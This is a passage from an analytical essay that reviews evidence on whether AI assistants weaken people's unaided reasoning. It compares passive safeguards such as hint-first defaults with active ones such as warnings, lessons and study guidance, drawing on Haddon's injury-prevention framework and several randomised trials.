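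What the nudge units did not test matters more for the comparison between passive and active protection. Their trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders. DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that changed a default, and they note that the units could rarely change defaults, which tend to have larger effects. So the 1.4 points are an estimate of what asking people achieves on a large scale. This modest effect supports the transfer argument, but the letters cost almost nothing per person, and a comparison at equal effort has to account for that.

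Separate figures for defaults are higher but imprecise. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates their effect at 0.58, with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00, based on 14 results. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, in which nudges that change the structure of a decision averaged 0.40 and nudges that provide information averaged 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. Defaults probably have a larger effect than messages, but how much larger is unknown. These studies measured choices, such as what people ate or whether they signed up for something, so they don't show that a default can maintain an ability.

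### Haddon's ten countermeasures for an assistant

Haddon's 1980 paper lists ten general strategies for reducing damage from any hazard. When these strategies are applied to an assistant, the hazard is a complete answer to a problem that the user needs to work through. The examples in the middle column are Haddon's.

| Countermeasure | Haddon's example | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the hazard from being created | Not producing thalidomide | Offer no assistant for the task |
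| Reduce the amount | Less lead in paint | Give a hint, so that the user hands over less of the work |
| Prevent its release | Pasteurising milk | Hold the answer back until the user has made an attempt |
| Slow or spread its release | Brakes, shutoff valves | Show the solution one step at a time |
| Separate in time or space | Walkways over hazards | Set aside lessons or shifts without the assistant |
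| Put up a barrier | Childproof caps | Require a teacher's code for full answers |
| Change its basic qualities | Breakaway roadside poles | Attach questions or a counterargument to the answer |
| Strengthen what is at risk | Immunisation | Teach the skill before giving access |
| Begin to counter the damage | Rescuing the shipwrecked | Test unaided performance and resume practice when it drops |
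| Repair and rehabilitate | Physical rehabilitation | Retrain people who have lost the skill |

Several of these exist or have advocates. The hint-first assistant in the fraction experiment reduces the amount handed over. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using reflective prompts and structured disagreement to change the quality of the answer.

Other protections against injury carry over badly to reasoning. Keeping thalidomide off the market did healthy people no harm, but an assistant that gave no answers would be useless to the many people whom answers don't harm. Barriers work against microbes because microbes can't plan a way around them, but a student whose assistant is locked may look for another way to get answers. Reducing the amount of a hazard carries over only in part. Less lead is always better, but a beginner with too little help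 gets stuck and may give up.

Of the strategies on Haddon's list, strengthening the person changes most when applied to reasoning. Haddon's examples of raising resistance included immunisation, which is fairly passive, as well as military basic training and athletic practice. Strengthening a reasoner is much more like training and practice because it takes repeated effort, so it is active protection. Haddon warned that his list was an aid to thinking, not a formula for specific cases.

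Haddon's paper also contains a better model for lost practice. Frostbite and scurvy come from a lack of something the body needs, and he called the missing heat or vitamin C a "negative agent". Dependence on an assistant is closer to scurvy than to a burn. A complete answer harms a student's arithmetic indirectly, by displacing the practice that the skill requires. Deficiencies can have passive remedies, such as the iodine that manufacturers add to salt, but students have to do the practice themselves.

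### An ability that lasts only through use

The most serious problem for the transfer argument is that people keep the ability to reason by reasoning. An air bag can require nothing of the passenger because keeping a skull unbroken doesn't depend on anything the passenger does. A safeguard for reasoning that required nothing of people would let the ability decay, so a safeguard can protect reasoning less the more closely it resembles an air bag. Taken strictly, "passive protection of reasoning" is close to a contradiction.

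It gets worse, because a reliable assistant is itself passive protection, namely against mistakes. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* describes a camera system that spots workers without protective equipment. When it is right 95% of the time, supervisors stop looking, and they lose practice at noticing whatever the cameras miss. The article separates preventing accidents, which better equipment can improve, from recovering when something goes wrong anyway, which depends on people who have rehearsed it. It holds that an organisation can't install this second capacity and has to build it through repetition. A manager who followed Haddon's preference and replaced watchful supervisors with cameras would be producing the very dependence at issue. (The article describes a mechanism and has no measurements of supervisors' skill, so how often this happens is an open question.)

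The objection rules out the air bag as a model, but not every passive safeguard, because practising involves both deciding to practise and doing it. When a school timetables physical education, pupils don't have to decide to exercise, but they still have to do the exercise. Similarly, a hint-first default can preserve an occasion for thought, though the user still has to think. The magazine's remedies work the same way. It recommends that organisations rehearse situations in which the AI is unavailable, and that they treat direct observation of the work as practice even when the system is reliable. If managers schedule these exercises, individual workers don't have to decide each day whether to practise.

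*Emotion Beyond Bias* makes a related distinction between behaviour that persists once a person has chosen it and behaviour that people must produce afresh each time. It places self-regulated learning in the second group and predicts that changes to the environment will have less effect there, because they replace self-regulation without building it. The review notes that this prediction is untested. A default in an assistant involves both kinds of behaviour, because the setting persists by itself but the user still has to make the effort every time.

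The calculation from effect and share therefore needs another factor, the proportion of protected people who use the opportunity to practice. Suppose 20% of students would select a study mode that gives hints, and nine in ten of them would do the work. That is 18% of all students. If hints were the default, the same students would presumably work on them too. If one in ten of the remaining 80% also tried because they were given a hint, the total would be 26%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for others. A default should produce at least as much practice as an opt-in mode with the same content, unless imposing it annoys people who would have chosen it, or choosing is part of what motivates them.

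The condition about content matters because a default has to suit everyone, while an opt-in mode can be more demanding. Practice with hints also doesn't guarantee a better result than practice alone, as the fraction experiment showed.

### Wanted, unseen and often useful

Air bags protect people from a crash nobody wants, but a default that withholds answers keeps students from something they do want. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that a nudge works if it points toward something the person already wanted. On this evidence, a default should help a student who wants to learn fractions but is tempted to ask for the answer late at night. It should do little for a student who only wants the homework finished, because that student will ask for the full answer or get it elsewhere. Protecting that student requires a constraint imposed by someone with the authority to do so, such as a school.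 A default is enough for adults who practise for their own purposes.

Whether to withhold an answer also depends on what the answer is for. The solution to an exercise has no use beyond the learning, so a student who doesn't get it loses little except time. An engineer who owes a client a cost estimate by five o'clock needs the estimate itself, and has a good reason to switch the default off.

The loss of reasoning skill is also slow and hard to see. Haddon proposed to define injuries as damage that shows within 48 hours, which excludes lead poisoning, but he saw no logical reason why the speed of damage should decide its priority. He observed that people who saw slow-motion films of crashes often said they had never understood what happened in one. Skill loss is too slow to notice rather than too fast, so detecting it requires testing people without the assistant at intervals.

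Active protection suffers more from this invisibility, because people have to make an effort now to prevent a loss they can't feel. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI and the New Frontier of Cognitive Safety* treats the erosion of judgment as a subtle workplace hazard that causes no immediate injury, yet it mainly recommends training and a culture that encourages checking. This remedy suits the hazard poorly, since workers would have to notice the hazard to apply the training. Defaults have a milder version of the same problem, because users notice the nuisance but never the benefit, so switching the default off seems harmless.

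The people who most need protection are therefore those whose loss of ability would be noticed too late. They include learners, who have no earlier ability to compare with, and people who must step in when a system fails. For the second group, the tasks to protect are the rare ones they don't practice in ordinary work. *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* suggests that managers ask what their staff could still do if the AI were unavailable for thirty days.

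Finally, a fractured skull has no benefits, whereas delegating part of a task often helps people. A default that withheld answers from everyone would burden the majority to protect a minority. The assistant cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, since a request to add ¾ and ⅖ reads the same from a pupil and from a carpenter. A default based on the wording of the question would therefore risk repeating the mistake made with early air bags. Basing the default on the setting, such as a school account or a training post, is safer. There, it should cover only the skills people are meant to learn and those they will need to check the assistant's work.

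### Paternalism and boosts

Deciding which of other people's abilities deserve protection is paternalistic. Supporters of nudging defend a mild form called libertarian paternalism, in which institutions may influence what people do as long as they respect people's freedom to choose (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022, *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*). A default with an opt-out respects that freedom, unlike a constraint. Supporters can add that an assistant needs some default for users who haven't changed its settings. Giving the complete answer straight away is also a default that steers people.

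Critics can reply that an adult who has decided never to do long division again has made a reasonable choice and doesn't need a company to question it at every request. This reply is strong when losing the skill would harm only the user. It is weaker for children. It is also weaker for doctors and engineers, because protecting their skills also protects patients and the public.

Haddon thought appeals to individual responsibility led to blaming the victim, and he accused car manufacturers of using them for years to avoid building safer cars. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the same accusation against AI developers. They cite Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless driving, and they criticise approaches to AI safety that end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and consumers.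 But they are equally suspicious of technical fixes, since they regard safety as a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines. On that view, a hint-first default would not be enough in a school that rewards only finished homework. The parallel with cars is also imperfect, because users ask for the answers they may come to depend on, whereas drivers never asked for a steering column that could kill them.

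Some people object less to the aim than to the method, which they see as influencing users without their knowledge. If nudges work as well when people know about them, designers can easily meet this objection by having the assistant state that it starts with hints and explain how to change that. *Inciting instead of coercing* (2022) reports that the team behind the 2022 meta-analysis asked for something similar, that governments use nudges only within democratic and transparent processes. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges may be much less effective than their supporters thought. If so, the arguments on both sides are weaker, because a default that barely changes behaviour neither threatens autonomy much nor brings much benefit.

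The rival approach is to train people's competence through interventions called "boosts". A boost for students who use an assistant might teach them to tell whether they have understood a solution or only followed it. Boosts respect autonomy because people can choose whether to use the competence. They are also a form of active protection, so they work only when people use what they have learned.

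The great attraction of boosts is that they could outlast the assistant's settings. *Emotion Beyond Bias* predicts that behaviour dependent on a supportive setting will revert once the support is gone, apart from any habit that has formed. With dependence on AI, this affects restraint more than skill. A student who has practised fractions under a hint-first default keeps that skill when using any other product, but may not keep the restraint, because the default exercised it for them. Next term they may ask an unrestricted assistant for complete answers in algebra. A successful boost would carry over to algebra as well.

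It is uncertain whether boosts succeed. The most studied similar intervention in education is the growth-mindset lesson, a short online module on the idea that ability can grow. In a national experiment, it raised the grades of lower-achieving students, depending on the norms of their school. But the average effect across studies is small, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites one synthesis in which it became negligible after allowing for study quality and bias. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled results for incentives, nudges and boosts from 269 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, with wide variation. Because that average combines all three approaches, it doesn't show which works best.

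*Emotion Beyond Bias* proposes a first step that requires no new trials. Researchers could sort the trials in existing meta-analyses by whether people had to choose once or produce the behaviour afresh each time, then check whether nudges were less effective and their effects faded sooner in the second group.

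## Experiments on what AI help does to unaided ability

Safeguards against dependence are worthwhile only if ordinary assistants weaken what people can do alone. Several research teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to practise with or without an assistant that gives complete answers on request, then testing everyone without it. The results conflict. Adults who practised fractions with an assistant did worse afterwards than those who had practised alone, and so did programmers who used one to learn a new tool. But undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with ChatGPT knew more about it than those who studied without it, even a week later.

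### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three of these trials for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 1,222 American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the first trial, 354 people received 15 fraction problems, progressing from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem with its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three, although the instructions had mentioned that the assistant would be missing for some problems. The control group worked through all 15 alone. Everyone could skip problems and saw the correct solution after a wrong answer.

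People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, while the control group solved 74%. Those who had lost it also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. Skipping explains only part of the gap, because they got about 71% of the problems they attempted right, compared with about 83% in the control group.

This trial has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, so the control group lost many of its weakest members before the comparison.

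Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed the second trial to avoid it. The 667 participants first tried three easy problems without help. The researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed an attention check, so nobody could pass the screening by copying from the assistant. The control group now had a sidebar too, with worked examples that disappeared before the test. This time the exclusion rates were nearly equal, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The gap was still statistically significant, and it was about as large among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance. Six points is therefore the better estimate for fractions, and the evidence that the assistant made people give up on fraction problems comes mostly from the flawed first trial.

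The third trial offers better evidence on giving up. It used pairs of short texts with multiple-choice questions, taken from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. After five questions with the assistant, participants answered 76% of the next three correctly, while the control group, who had worked alone, answered 89% correctly. The assistant group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group skipped 1%. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. Only 168 people remained after exclusions.

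The paper offers two explanations for the loss of persistence. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. The trials tested neither explanation, and a simpler possible explanation for the fraction results is that people who copied answers had practised less. In both fraction trials, one of the three test problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which would favour anyone who had worked it out the first time.

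### Whether paid participants had a reason to persist

Participants earned a flat fee of a few dollars, and the instructions stressed that it did not depend on correct answers, so they could raise their hourly pay only by finishing sooner. A sceptic could argue that they had no reason to struggle with a three-step fraction problem, and that their skipping therefore reveals little about how students or employees would behave.

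The control group had the same pay and the same reasons to hurry, so low stakes alone cannot produce a difference between the groups, but they could make it larger. A weak motive might keep someone going after ten minutes of calculating unaided, but not someone who has just lost AI help. With an exam grade at stake, the second person might be annoyed but carry on. Repeating the trial with a bonus for each correct answer would show how much of the effect depends on low stakes.

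flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI*, a blog post, makes a broader objection. It argues that a ten-minute session with an assistant primed with the answers shows how fast dependence sets in under engineered conditions, and that researchers should look instead at sustained use in real work, such as endoscopists who find less unaided after months of AI-assisted colonoscopy. Liu and colleagues concede much of this. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use. But a short trial can randomise who gets the assistant, which is hard to do with years of practice in a hospital.

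### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fraction trial, participants who had been given the assistant reported how they had used it. 61% had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. On the test, those who asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who did not use the assistant solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

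People who asked for answers may have done worse than people who asked for hints for reasons other than how they used the assistant, so this result is not a strong argument for a hint-first default. The experiment assigned access to the assistant at random, but participants chose how to use it, and the paper says that the differences between these groups are not necessarily causal. For example, the people who ignored the assistant had practised alone, just like the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. They were probably more diligent or better at arithmetic to begin with, or lucky, since there were only 37 of them. Similar differences could separate the people who asked for hints from those who asked for answers. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those are a poor guide to how someone handles a harder problem when bored.

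The randomised comparison allows a rough estimate if we assume that the assistant did no harm to people who asked for hints or ignored it. The whole six-point loss would then have come from the 61% who asked for answers, and they would have lost about ten points on average.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some of them spent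 up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for those who had it, and more of these errors involved the central ideas of Trio. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by resolving them. The experiment did not isolate this cause, but their explanation fits the comparison of dependence with scurvy, in which the harm comes from missing practice. Programmers also need debugging skills to check code that an assistant has written.

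The researchers used screen recordings to sort the programmers who had the assistant into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were between 24% and 39% in three of the patterns and between 65% and 86% in the others. Four people who had the assistant write everything and pasted in the result averaged 39%. Two people who also had it write the code, but then asked it to explain what it had written, averaged 86%. The difference is large, but it comes from six people who chose their own way of working, so an experiment would be needed to test whether asking for explanations raised the scores.

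The programmers also had a reason to delegate. They received a flat $150, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study, the programmers knew a quiz would follow. But a good score earned them nothing, and few of them would have needed Trio the next day.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on their first recruitment platform, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking participants not to use outside help, though they required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. Hidden use of AI could bias online trials like these in either direction, depending on which group did more of it and when.

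### Judging the news

A chatbot can greatly help people reason about whether a claim is true while it is available. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, then discussed each one with a chatbot that argued for the correct verdict. When they judged the headlines again, their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher. Each session ended with new items that participants judged alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fabricated items for real ones.

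The study provides good evidence that the conversations taught no lasting skill, but much weaker evidence that they reduced existing skill. Every participant used the chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who went without it over the same month. The unaided judgments came at the end of each session, when people were tired, and by the third session they may have been tired of the exercise itself. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause and infer that people partly recovered between sessions. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any contact with the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the month, a difference that chance could explain.

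A larger study with a control group points the same way. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared people in the United States, India and Singapore who had a fact-checking chatbot, simpler fact-checking support or no support. After a week, the people who had received support had not become better at telling true from false relative to the control group. The chatbot users had become slightly worse, at the edge of statistical significance. For fact-checking, the case for protection rests more on the absence of any gain than on a proven loss. People who consult a chatbot about every doubtful headline will be right more often, but they will probably continue to need it as much as before.

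### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They brought 211 Middlebury College undergraduates into computer rooms and assigned each one blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, topics that few of them knew much about. The students had 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the other half could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Then everyone took a short test without aids. About a week later, 204 came back for a longer test and a second essay, again unaided.

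Students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on the first test, and those with access scored 6.7 points higher. This is 0.27 standard deviations, which is more than most educational interventions achieve. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, which is also 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the second, longer test. These averages include the third of students with access who never opened ChatGPT, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

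While students had access to AI, their essays were only slightly better than those of students without it, and the difference could be due to chance. In the second session, when everyone wrote alone, the students who had earlier had access unexpectedly wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. Their overall marks were also higher, but not significantly. These results matter because an essay requires more reasoning than a multiple-choice test of facts and concepts.

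Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules in the first session. Contractor and Reyes roughly estimate that this cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on the first test. It is less likely to explain the advantage a week later. The participants were able students at a selective college, and the quarter with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. The researchers therefore warn that AI may widen the gap between weaker and stronger students.

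*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares its result with 13 other randomised experiments in which learners practised with AI and took a test without it, and reports an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Some results were clearly negative, including the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered later exam scores by 17%. The average is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because many of the experiments used a chatbot that acted as a coach or had a teacher guiding the sessions. It also leaves out the trials by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, all of which found losses.

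### Why the results differ

Chance probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. Allowing for sampling error, the effect was roughly between 0.02 and 0.51 standard deviations in the first session at Middlebury, and between −0.36 and −0.03 in the second fraction trial. The trials differed in what the assistant could do, what the test measured and what people gained from doing well.

| Trial | Work the assistant could take over | What the test measured | Reward for a good result | Effect of access, in standard deviations |
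|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction trial | Solving the problems | Solving similar problems | None | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading trial | Answering the questions | Answering similar questions | None | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Writing the code | Concepts, reading code, debugging | None | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | Explaining the topic, drafting the essay | Facts and concepts | Lottery tickets | +0.27 |

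The task probably matters most. Solving fractions was the practice that the test required, and the assistant could do all of it. At Middlebury the assistant could write the essay, but the main test was about the topic. Students with access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, so ChatGPT took over work that the test did not measure and left more time for work that it did. Even the students who mainly had ChatGPT write for them did no worse on either test than students without access. If delegating were harmful whatever the task, they should have fallen behind. (They too had chosen how to use it, so this is only suggestive.)

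*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) fits this pattern. Its participants answered questions about a task they had just completed, and those who had used AI did no worse once it was gone. People with less education did slightly better. Like the test at Middlebury, these questions tested memory and understanding of the material, not the ability to carry out a procedure unaided.

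Incentives differed as well. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery whose prizes came to about $14 per student. Students also could not leave until 50 minutes had passed, so handing the essay to ChatGPT did not get them out any sooner. In the other trials, participants either had good reason to work fast or were told to. Homework resembles both situations, because students have an exam to prepare for but can stop as soon as the work is done. Contractor and Reyes, who measured learning in a fixed amount of time, do not conclude from their result that wider use of AI would raise learning overall, since many students use it to spend less time on their work.

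As one would expect, people relied on AI for answers more in the second fraction trial than at Middlebury. In the fraction trial, 61% of the people with the assistant mainly asked it for answers. At Middlebury, only 32% of those who used ChatGPT mainly had it do the work for them, while 49% mainly used it for explanations and similar help. But how people use AI in a trial depends partly on the task and the incentives, so the difference in use is not a separate explanation. People working on fractions could copy the answers, whereas students had to understand CRISPR to win lottery tickets by answering questions about it.

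To learn how the pattern of use affects unaided ability, researchers have to assign it at random. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) came close by varying what it cost participants to ask for help with logic puzzles. Between the first and last rounds, both unaided, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct items a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak because even the largest difference could plausibly be due to chance.

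The delay before the test does not explain why the results conflict. The losses in the fraction trials could be a brief reaction to having the assistant removed, but Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui that found lasting losses in performance among undergraduates after coursework with AI. Most of the gain at Middlebury, by contrast, remained a week after the session.

Protection is therefore needed against a narrower harm than the fraction trials alone suggest. An ordinary assistant seems to weaken people's unaided ability when it can do the work they need to practise and they have a reason to let it. If a safeguard had stopped ChatGPT from explaining blockchain to the Middlebury students, they would probably have learned less.

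Active protection also requires people to notice when they are in the harmful situation, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help rated their success in a later unaided round higher than the control group did, but they had not reliably played better. Those who did best with the help tended to do worse without it. The programmers in the Trio study judged themselves more accurately. Those with the assistant reported learning less than the control group did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. But they wrote this after the quiz, when it was too late to work differently.

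## Experiments that ask users to behave differently

Some of the programmers who learned Trio with an assistant wrote that they had been lazy, but realised it only after the quiz. Warnings, lessons, guidance and feedback can give people this kind of information while they can still act on it. Researchers have tried all of these with AI assistants, and most of them changed people's behaviour in some way. Few researchers then tested people without the assistant, and none showed a benefit lasting beyond a few weeks.

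### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings that an AI can be wrong are meant to reduce over-reliance. When they work, people accept fewer wrong answers, but they don't necessarily practise more.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had people classify images with mock AI advice that got worse for part of the experiment. They told some participants to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions. According to a summary by TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, the instruction to be sceptical did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. One plausible reason is that telling people to distrust advice in general does not help them tell good advice from bad, so they reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

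*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports better results from three experiments, which also tested people without the AI. People who classify things with a biased AI can pick up its systematic error and repeat it when they decide alone, a case of mis-skilling. In one experiment, participants learned the AI's error rate beforehand, and in another they read a general warning that it might make mistakes. Both groups followed fewer biased recommendations than uninformed participants did and did not adopt the AI's error. In the remaining experiment, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI, but it made them less likely to repeat the bias on their own.

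So a warning can keep people from learning a particular mistake, but these experiments did not test whether it can get them to practise a skill they would otherwise hand over. General warnings helped in one set of experiments and not in the other, so the wording of the warnings doesn't explain why the results differ from those of Peters and Scharlau.

Warnings about errors should also become less useful as assistants improve, because there will be fewer errors to look out for.

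### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested an AI literacy lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Half of them spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and the other half read only a brief general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

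Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the control group, and rejected 37% of its correct ones, compared with 19%. Overall, they wrongly accepted or rejected its advice in 43% of cases, compared with 38% in the control group. The text therefore seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at judging its advice. Only the rise in rejected correct advice was statistically significant, and the trial had too few students to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance.

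A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop. They discussed common faults in AI answers, then worked in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good response, testing it and revising it. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

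Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% among pupils who did not attend. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent from the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

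Clerc and colleagues did not test pupils without the chatbot, and they say that the study does not show lasting learning. The workshop taught pupils to supervise a chatbot, which is a valuable form of checking but may not protect them against dependence. One of its main successes was that pupils asked the chatbot more questions. A pupil could become very good at supervising a chatbot and still be unable to solve the science problem alone.

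Lessons can also try to change which questions people ask an assistant. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both reduced people's intention to ask riskier questions without affecting their intention to ask less risky ones. This effect was more selective than the general suspicion among the Estonian students. But the trial measured intentions, and the seat belt surveys showed that intentions can be far from behaviour. In another experiment, chess students clicked for help even though they knew the risk of relying on it.

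### Guidance before an exam

The best evidence from a real course comes from *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026). Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT with ten semesters of material from an econometrics course at a Chilean university and made it available to all students. He then ran two randomised trials with about 300 of them, one on whether they used the assistant and the other on how they used it.

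Before the midterm exam, a third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant, with a link, an example and a short video. The share who had used it was 11 percentage points higher among these students than in the control group, where it was 51%. Their midterm results were 0.05 standard deviations higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

Before the final exam, Gallegos drew new groups and sent half of the students three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails recommended treating it as a tutor that reasons step by step, supplied prompts for generating practice questions and getting feedback, and told students to verify the answers. On the final exam, these students scored 3.5 points out of 100 higher than the control group, or 0.22 standard deviations, and about 77% of them passed, compared with 65%. Among business students, whose exam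 had multiple-choice and open questions, the whole gain came from the open questions, which required structured reasoning.

This is an impressive result for three emails. The exam was on paper, and students could not enter the master's stage of their degree without passing the course. The trial probably understates the effect of the guidance, because 35% of the control group reported having seen it, about half of those through other students.

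The title's claim that guidance matters more than adoption is less secure. The effect of encouragement could plausibly lie between −0.17 and 0.28 standard deviations, and the effect of guidance between 0.02 and 0.41. These ranges overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The exams also differed in their stakes, which were lower for the midterm. But the guidance emails and the encouragement both raised use of the assistant by 11 points, so greater use alone probably doesn't explain the better exam results with guidance, which supports Gallegos's reading.

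The emails may have worked partly by getting students to do more practice questions, with or without AI. Gallegos acknowledges that they could have affected study habits directly. That would still help protect people's abilities, but it would mean that some of the benefit came from good study advice. The trial also can't show whether guided use of AI is better than no AI, because 95% of the control group used other AI tools to study. The emails went out at the end of November for an exam at the end of the semester, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasted into the following year.

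These students already wanted what the emails offered. A student who only needs to hand in a worksheet might well have deleted all three.

### Training in reasoning alongside ChatGPT

Another approach is to train people to think better and let them use the assistant as they like. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. The students had to recommend ways of marketing the university's merchandise store. Some had access to ChatGPT, some first did an exercise in causal reasoning, some had both, and some had neither. The exercise was a game with examples, questions and feedback, and had nothing to do with AI. It counts as a boost because it taught students to explain why a solution might work and when it might fail.

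Access to ChatGPT raised students' marks by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The exercise did not raise marks, but students who did it gave better explanations and produced a wider range of ideas. Students who had access to ChatGPT and also did the exercise showed both benefits, and OpenAI concludes that the two are complementary.

The full paper on the trial, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, includes results that isolate the exercise's effect on unaided reasoning. Among students without ChatGPT, those who had done the exercise scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who had not on explaining why an idea would work, and about 0.85 higher on stating when it would fail. Students who had only ChatGPT did not improve on either. Students who had done the exercise kept using what they had learned when ChatGPT was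 open in another tab.

But the students wrote their recommendations right after the exercise, and the researchers had asked them to use its methods. Asirvatham and colleagues report no later test, so the trial doesn't show whether the skill lasted or whether students who used ChatGPT retained less of it. The researchers also randomised 13 classes rather than individual students. With only about three classes in each condition, one unusually good or tired class could noticeably shift the results.

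In its own account, OpenAI says students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", because they still had to decide what to ask and what to submit. Asirvatham and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI, interpret the results similarly but more cautiously in the paper, and concede that their design did not trace how students were thinking. A student could have asked ChatGPT to explain why each idea might fail and pasted in the reply.

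### Feedback after every exercise

Maier and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on active protection in August 2026, with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. One group practised with the assistant alone, a second also received feedback on their own use of it, a third had the assistant and a points scheme that rewarded effort, and a fourth had the assistant with both measures. A fifth group practised without AI. Everyone worked on ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then took a test of six new problems alone. Those with the assistant knew from the start that they would not have it on the test, but their pay did not depend on how they did.

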